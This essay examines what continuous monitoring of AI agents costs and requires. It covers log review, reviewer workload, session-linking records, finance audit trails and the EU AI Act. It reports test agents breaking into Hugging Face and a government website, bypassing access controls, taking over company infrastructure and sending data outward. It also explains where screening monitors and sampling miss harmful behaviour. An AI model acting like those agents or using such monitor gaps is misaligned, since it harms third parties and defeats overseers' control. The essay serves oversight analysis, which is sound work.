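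Investigators study the alerts that came before a disaster but rarely go back to the false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings found this selection bias in research on collapsing ecosystems. Suppose a company sees 200 strange agent behaviours a month and one of them leads to serious harm. Stopping work for all 200 would mean 199 needless interruptions. That could still be worthwhile if the harm were more than 200 times as bad as an interruption, but the team would soon come under pressure to stop less often.

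The argument that the warning signs were clear only in hindsight is convincing for the file in April and the first note in May. It is much weaker for 27 June, when responders had already established that agents were using an improvised message board and reaching other parts of the network through the store. The responders had some reason to be relaxed, because the test was meant to measure hacking skills and some suspicious activity was expected. But they could have seen that agents were working outside the test without foreseeing an attack on another company. By 5 July, they also knew that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and staff restarted the tests two days later.

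OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after learning what had happened, so the claim is weak evidence of how the system would handle something unfamiliar. Staff also received an even earlier alert, on 27 June, and did not act on it. The more important change may be the rule that staff pause the activity unless they can quickly show that an alert is false, which would have required a pause on 27 June because that alert was true.

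Judgments about the flash crash and the accounting agent depend less on hindsight. The exchange installed its pause without knowing which trader would trigger it, and a firm can cap an agent's spending without predicting a corrupted ledger entry. OpenAI could use a blind test to check its own case for hindsight. It could mix the file from 27 June with a few hundred other alerts from the same months, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and ask experienced responders which runs they would have stopped. If they picked out the June alert and let most of the others continue, the sign was clear enough at the time. If they stopped nearly everything, or missed the June alert again, the fault lay more in the information available than in the decision.

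## What continuous, detailed analysis would require

By early October 2026, OpenAI had spent about a month searching its agents' old records for other incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. The archive holds about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *50 петабайт улик*, puts the cost of the search at more than $500,000 a day and the computing at about 7,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. A company that wanted to catch feedback loops as they form would have to run a similar search every day and finish in time to act on the results. It would also need records that connect one session to the next, and staff with permission to stop a loop.

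### Computing

Spread over 7,000 chips, $500,000 a day comes to about $3 per chip per hour. That is roughly what such chips cost to rent, so the $500,000 probably covers the computing and little of the staff time. If OpenAI took the chips from other projects, the real loss is the research those projects would have done with them. Storage is much cheaper. At an illustrative $0.02 per gigabyte per month, keeping 50 petabytes costs about $1 million a month, compared with more than $15 million for the analysis.

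Even on that budget, OpenAI cannot be reading everything closely. One person would need about 66 million years to read the archive as plain English text without a break, according to a company post quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). That is about 12.5 quadrillion tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model's single pass through them would cost $1.25 billion, or nearly seven years of spending at $500,000 a day. The review will probably take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. So most of the records must be getting a very cheap check or none at all, unless much of the archive is repetition or isn't text. Antipov describes several rounds of AI screening that narrow down the records before staff look at the remaining cases.

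The screening looks for agents that changed websites, bypassed access controls or used passwords or other credentials. One agent's record is usually enough to show such an act. The refund loop would pass every round, even with twice as many chips, because none of its sessions contains a forbidden act. To detect it, OpenAI would need the evaluators to examine how sessions affect one another.

Analysts may also need to look for something different after an incident. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Searching the records once is rarely enough, because a company that learns of a new kind of fault may have to search them again.

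Searching late also delays discovery. In June, OpenAI's agents got into a New South Wales government website and reached non-public data on bushfires. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September, at least about three months later. In *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, Kitson (2026) attributes the delay to the amount of data. After about a month, the review had found no other intrusion as serious as the one at Hugging Face.

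Close reading costs far more than screening. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying activity mostly from one week, when about 1,200 agents used the message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the researchers used about $400,000 in computing credits, partly on experiments. That works out to about $330 per agent.

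Collecting records takes computing too. OpenAI's internal platform for infrastructure logs processes over nine petabytes a day, which would fill the 50-petabyte archive in less than six days. CNCF's *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%* describes how engineers switched off one feature of the software that gathers these logs and freed 30,000 processor cores, which could run a good deal of analysis.

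For live traffic, companies usually express the cost of monitoring as a share of the computing that the monitored model uses. Anthropic's classifiers, which check conversations for content that violates its policies, added over 20% in 2025. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that Anthropic has since cut this from 23% to about 1%. It runs a lightweight check on all traffic and reserves the expensive analysis for the small share that the check flags:

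overhead = a + f × b

Here a is the computing used by the light check, b is the computing used by the full analysis, and f is the share of traffic that gets the full analysis. If the light check uses 0.5% as much computing as the model itself, the full analysis uses 24%, and 2% of traffic needs it, the total is about 1%.

This saving depends on the light check catching problems. To guard against problems its first check misses, OpenAI passes on a random 5% of what that check clears. In the example above, this would add about 1.2 percentage points of overhead, more than the rest of the system combined. OpenAI's new safety monitoring has a much higher overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The two companies' systems do different jobs, so the gap does not show that OpenAI's is wasteful.

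Neither figure covers comparing sessions with one another. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in 2024, comes closer to doing this. It has a model summarise each conversation, then groups similar summaries and describes each group. Anthropic once used it to find a network of accounts producing spam, although no single conversation broke the company's rules. Anthropic put the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, analysing ten million short conversations would cost about $4,900 a day if a system handled that many daily, though long agent sessions would cost many times more.

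At a large retailer, Clio could plausibly detect the refund loop as a growing group of refused refunds, but it would not show that one refusal had led to the next. Clio also hides groups below a minimum size to protect privacy, so the loop would have to spread before anyone could see it.

### Reviewers

A company that runs ten million agent sessions a day, with a monitor that wrongly flags only 0.1% of them, would get 10,000 false alarms a day. In OpenAI's review, each case that reaches staff takes them between 45 minutes and several days, because they have to match the logs against what the model did and what access it had. Even at 45 minutes each, the false alarms alone would take 7,500 hours a day. The company would need 1,250 people each reviewing for six hours a day, or roughly 2,000 staff to cover weekends and holidays as well.

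One contractor who rates real ChatGPT conversations earns over $50 an hour, according to Point.md's *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT*. At a rough wage of $50 an hour, the company would spend $375,000 a day, or about $137 million a year. This assumes 45 minutes per case, which is the low end. If one case in 20 took three full days, the average would rise to about 1.6 hours and the cost would more than double.

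Most of the alerts reviewed would turn out to be false. If 100 sessions a day have a real problem and the monitor catches 80 of them, fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. A reviewer who handles eight alerts a day would see a real one about every 16 working days. Computer security teams already do similar work, and Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones. They also point out that reviewing a bank's agents requires someone who can tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one, and such people are harder to hire.

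AI investigators could do most of this work. If an AI dismisses 95% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismisses 10% of the real ones, staff are left with 572 alerts a day, about one in eight of them real. Reviewing these would take about 430 hours a day. The company would miss eight real problems a day, probably including the least familiar ones.

To detect feedback loops, it makes more sense to review groups of similar alerts than single ones. If the 10,000 alerts fall into 300 groups, staff can read a couple from each and watch which groups grow. A group of odd refusals that doubles every week matters, even though a single odd refusal is trivial. This method works only for loops whose sessions raise alerts.

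Inside an AI company, the amount of work to check is growing faster than the staff. OpenAI's research organisation now runs 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the Indian news agency ANI. If a person could check a day of agent work in one hour, checking all of it would take nearly 40% of every human workday.

Some of the work falls on outsiders who never agreed to do it. From May 2026, agents used a German programming wiki as a bulletin board and made more than 15,000 edits in about two months. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* describes how the site's moderator deleted pages by hand every evening for six weeks. Over one five-day period, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. A reviewer with fixed capacity can contain a loop only while it is small, and this one was already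 too large for one person working a few spare minutes a night.

### Records that follow an effect

Even with unlimited time, a reviewer would need to know which records belong together. To follow the refund loop, an engineer needs to know which session wrote each note and which notes each session read. Memory histories like Latitude's provide this information for a single store. Tracking it across every file, message and database would take a lot of engineering work, and the result could be hard to interpret.

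If every session reads 20 notes, each written by a different session, a refusal has up to 20 possible sources one step back, 400 two steps back and 8,000 three steps back. The links between sessions show what an agent could have copied, but not whether it did. To find out which links spread refusals, the operator would still have to run an experiment, such as giving some sessions a frozen copy of the notes.

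When an AI agent's activity affects another organization, it is often hard to establish even whose agent was responsible. The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes test edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and millions of automated requests. The foundation believes that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and it complains about how much effort it took to investigate and attribute the activity. The research lab Transluce had similar difficulty attributing attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Transluce found the attempts consistent with other activity it had attributed to OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute them to those agents. It reported the attempts to the Canadian government on 28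 September, four months after the first one.

A signed identifier on every outgoing request would make monitoring easier. It could be a random number that only the AI company can match to a session, so a website could quote it in a complaint without learning anything about the user. A server outside the agent's control would have to add the identifier, and an agent that reached the internet by an unintended route, as happened at OpenAI, would bypass that server. The identifiers would therefore be more useful for detecting ordinary loops, such as shopping agents that all rush to one provider, than for detecting break-ins.

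Identifiers that track an effect across sessions can also track a person. Labelling the notes instead of the customers avoids part of the problem, since a note's ID does not show who asked for the refund, though its text might. OpenAI runs a privacy filter over ChatGPT conversations before contractors read them, but Point.md reports that the company itself warns the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references to private information. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the number of contractors in the hundreds. Any monitoring plan that depends on large-scale human review would expose more conversations in the same way.

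Sharing logs between companies increases the risk. OpenAI found that some agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The outside company's logs may then hold data that neither side can freely pass to an investigator. For many loops, the companies could first exchange only IDs and timestamps, then ask for the text once the IDs showed a chain looping back on itself.

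Detecting slow loops requires old records, but companies have good reasons to delete personal data. A compromise would be to delete the text after a few months and keep the IDs and times for years. An engineer could then still see that a chain existed, though not what had passed along it.

Records can also go missing without anyone noticing. After a change in November 2025, OpenAI stopped recording some audit events for business customers, including the creation and deletion of access keys. It had no alert for a drop in the volume of these logs, and learned of the gap from customers' reports in February 2026. It could only partly recover the missing entries, because neither its own systems nor its cloud provider had kept a full history of the changes. Comparing the number of keys created each day with the number of log entries for new keys would probably have revealed the gap within a day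 or two.

Outsiders depend on what a company chooses to publish. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. Another company trying to trace a feedback loop through OpenAI's agents could have worked only from the published cases.

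### What finance has built

US regulators faced the same problem after the 2010 flash crash, when no single set of records covered an order's full path from broker to exchange. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered exchanges and brokers to build one, now called the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks each order for US-listed shares and options from the moment a broker receives it, through every change and every transfer between firms, to the trade or cancellation. It takes in hundreds of billions of records on a busy day. Its 2025 budget was about $250 million, several times what regulators expected when they approved the plan in 2016.

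That is about $1 million per trading day, roughly twice what OpenAI spends on its log review. The exchanges and brokers also have an easier task, because a broker can do only a limited number of things with an order and standard codes cover nearly all of them, whereas an agent's note about refunds can mean many things. The law also required exchanges and brokers to use one format, and AI companies have no such requirement.

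Even so, the audit trail could not stop a crash, because firms have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report. It also leaves out futures, so it would record only part of the 2010 loop, which began in E-mini contracts and spread to shares. In February 2025, after years of privacy objections, the commission let brokers stop reporting most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Investigators can still follow a customer's orders through a coded identifier and then ask the broker who the customer is.

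EU rules on trading algorithms cover the minutes that an audit trail misses. A firm must monitor its algorithms in real time, and its system must produce alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm also needs limits on the price and size of orders and a way to cancel all its open orders at once. Another rule, which could also interrupt a feedback loop, requires the system to switch off an algorithm after it has repeated its strategy a set number of times and keep it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

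Finance therefore splits continuous monitoring and detailed analysis between two systems. The five-second alerts cover a short list of things that software can measure without understanding them. The detailed record arrives the next morning and helps people find causes. An AI company could copy this division fairly cheaply, with immediate limits on spending, repetition and shared traffic, and a nightly job that links the day's sessions. The nightly job would be fast enough for the Amazon book price and for most loops that run through shared notes or retraining, but the operator would have to rely on the immediate limits alone for a loop that doubles every ten minutes.

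### Who may stop the loop

Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that two members of the US Congress introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Being able to stop a system does not ensure that anyone will do so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that OpenAI could have stopped its test on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that this was unnecessary. Someone must have the authority to stop the system, know that they have it, and be free to use it on incomplete evidence.

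How much evidence they need depends on how fast the harm is growing. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, pausing at once instead of waiting for a decision is worthwhile when

p × S > (1 − p) × C

where S is the harm that an immediate pause would prevent and C is the cost of a needless one. Say a loop has done $2,000 of damage, a decision takes an hour, and one alarm in ten is real. If the damage doubles every hour, an immediate pause saves $2,000 when the alarm is real, so it is worthwhile only if a needless pause costs less than about $220. If the damage doubles every ten minutes, the pause saves $126,000, and the company should accept needless pauses that cost up to $14,000 each. Fast loops therefore justify automatic pauses even when most alarms are false.

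The disruption from a needless pause also depends on how much it stops. Pausing one session for 15 minutes annoys one customer, but pausing a whole product 10,000 times a day is impossible. A useful option between these is to cut the route that sustains the feedback loop and leave the agents running. If the retailer makes the shared notes file read-only, no new refusals can enter it, and the agents can go on serving customers. They will still read the old false notes, so the harm will continue, but it will stop building on itself. Restoring yesterday's copy of the file would also remove the false notes added since then, but it would lose a day of useful notes.

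Software should be able to pause a session or freeze a shared file by itself, and any engineer on call should be able to stop a whole group of agents without asking first. Restarting should be harder than stopping, as it is under the EU trading rules, where a named person has to switch the algorithm back on. OpenAI's staff restarted their tests on 7 July, when the leaders of the response did not know about the message board. Requiring someone to explain what the agents were doing before anyone restarted the tests might have helped more that week than a faster alarm.

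Automatic pauses can be dangerous when many systems use them together. In 2010, trading firms' separate safety limits took many of the remaining buyers out of a falling market. An agent that depends on another's output may mistake a pause for a fault, then pause too or guess the missing input. An operator can test for this by pausing agents at a quiet hour and seeing what else stops.

The logs, monitors and stop controls also have to be out of reach of the agents they apply to.

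In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI argues that tests before release never perfectly match real use, so they should be paired with limited, monitored deployment and the ability to intervene, pause or roll back. A small deployment makes all three easier. But it can miss harmful loops between agents, because a loop's gain may be below 1 with ten agents reading one file and well above 1 with a thousand.

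### What EU law asks for

The EU AI Act is unusual in mentioning feedback loops by name. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must address any such loops with suitable measures.

That covers a lending model retrained on its own decisions, but it is doubtful that it covers the refund agents. Their model never changes, only the notes it reads, so a lawyer could argue that the system does not learn. The retailer probably has a simpler defence, since customer service over refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Loops that run through users' habits or competitors' prices fall outside the article unless the system learns from the results.

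Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Companies must generally keep these logs for at least six months. The article does not require links between sessions or between companies, and a developer could comply by keeping logs like the default traces, which omit what the agent read and wrote. Six months may also be too short to detect a loop that closes once a quarter, when the model is retrained.

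Article 72 comes closest to what monitoring a loop needs. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life and, where relevant, to analyse its interaction with other AI systems. A provider that took this seriously would have to measure something like the exposure and copying rates in Vaid's experiments. But the article sets no time limit for detecting a problem. The EU's trading rules require an alert within five seconds. The AI Act's nearest equivalent is a deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of one, with no limit on how long becoming aware may take.

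These duties do not bind anyone yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. EU lawmakers have since agreed to move it to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. For at least another year, companies can mostly choose whether to monitor continuously.

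### Full coverage or a cheaper mix

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that constantly monitoring agent logs sounded like "101 of agent monitoring". That is hard to dispute for crude monitoring, but detailed monitoring is more expensive, as a rough budget for the company with ten million sessions a day shows. The budget assumes that each session costs $0.05 to run, that an evaluator adds 20% to the computing for every session it reads, and that reviewers earn $50 an hour.

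| Daily cost | Full coverage | Cheaper mix |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks on every session | $100,000 for a full evaluator | $5,000 for two-stage screening |
| Full evaluator on a 1% sample | Already covered | $1,000 |
| Grouping summaries of all sessions | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Human review at 45 minutes a case | $375,000 for 10,000 cases | $7,500 for 200 cases |
| Total | $480,000 | $18,500 |

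Running the agents costs $500,000 a day, and full coverage would cost nearly as much. The cheaper mix costs about 4% of that. AI investigators that dismissed most false alarms would bring full coverage down to about $126,000 a day, plus the cost of running the investigators. These totals leave out the engineers who build and maintain the monitoring, who could easily cost more than the cheaper mix.

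With the cheaper mix, the company detects loops later. If it samples shared records at 1% and keeps every session that touches a sampled record, a loop confined to one record has a 1 in 100 chance of being in the sample. Once the loop has spread to 69 records, after about six doublings, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them reaches 50%. The cheaper mix could therefore delay detection by about half a year for a loop that doubles every month, and by about six hours for one that doubles every hour, during which the harm grows about 70-fold.

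The company can shorten that wait by choosing the sample well. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest grading agents by the risk of their task, so that an agent summarising meetings gets less monitoring than one running compliance checks on a loan. This suits one-off failures, but a loop can carry an error from the meeting summary into the loan check, so the number of agents that read an agent's output is a better guide for loops. The retailer's notes file would rank near the top by this measure because every session reads it, even though refund notes don't seem high-stakes. Grading by task will also reduce monitoring less over time, because more of the tools agents use are for taking action, such as editing files and making payments. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of such tools grew from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

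Keeping all the records is more valuable than analysing them all, because the fault that matters may be one that nobody is looking for yet, and operators cannot search traces they have discarded. At an illustrative one megabyte per session, 90 days of sessions come to 900 terabytes, which would cost about $18,000 a month to store at the earlier price. Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical for a bank to retain and process everything. Their view is reasonable for processing, and for monitoring services that make every record instantly searchable, but raw storage is a small expense, and privacy is a stronger objection to keeping everything.

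Monitoring built after a breach is not always more expensive than monitoring built before it, although they argue that it is. Analysing an old record costs about as much as analysing a new one, and possibly less, since computing gets cheaper and investigators know what they want to find. The drawbacks of waiting are the harm done in the meantime and the loss of records.

Standing experiments can detect some of what sampling misses. The company could permanently give a random 0.1% of its sessions, or 10,000 a day, a frozen copy of the shared notes. If agents normally refuse 10% of requests, one day of data would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 0.8 percentage points in refusal rates between the frozen group and everyone else, and a week would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.3. Reviewers don't have to read anything until a difference appears, and the comparison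 works even if each session looks ordinary. For systems that produce scores, adding small random noise to predictions serves the same purpose.

A frozen copy goes out of date, however, and its sessions will start to differ because they lack useful new notes. Refreshing it every month fixes this but also brings in any errors the loop has added since. The company could keep copies that are a week, a month and a year old. A new returns policy would create a single jump between copies made before and after a known date, while a loop would produce a gap that widened steadily with the age of the copy.

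Hard limits are the only part of the mix that works without waiting for evidence. Srikumar and Nguyen object that constraints assume a company can predict its failures. That objection applies to a rule against opening a particular file, but much less to a spending cap, which would have stopped the accounting agent even if no one had foreseen a corrupted ledger entry. The company only has to guess which quantity will grow out of control. In the refund loop, that quantity would be the share of requests refused, and a retailer could set a limit on it today using its own sales records.
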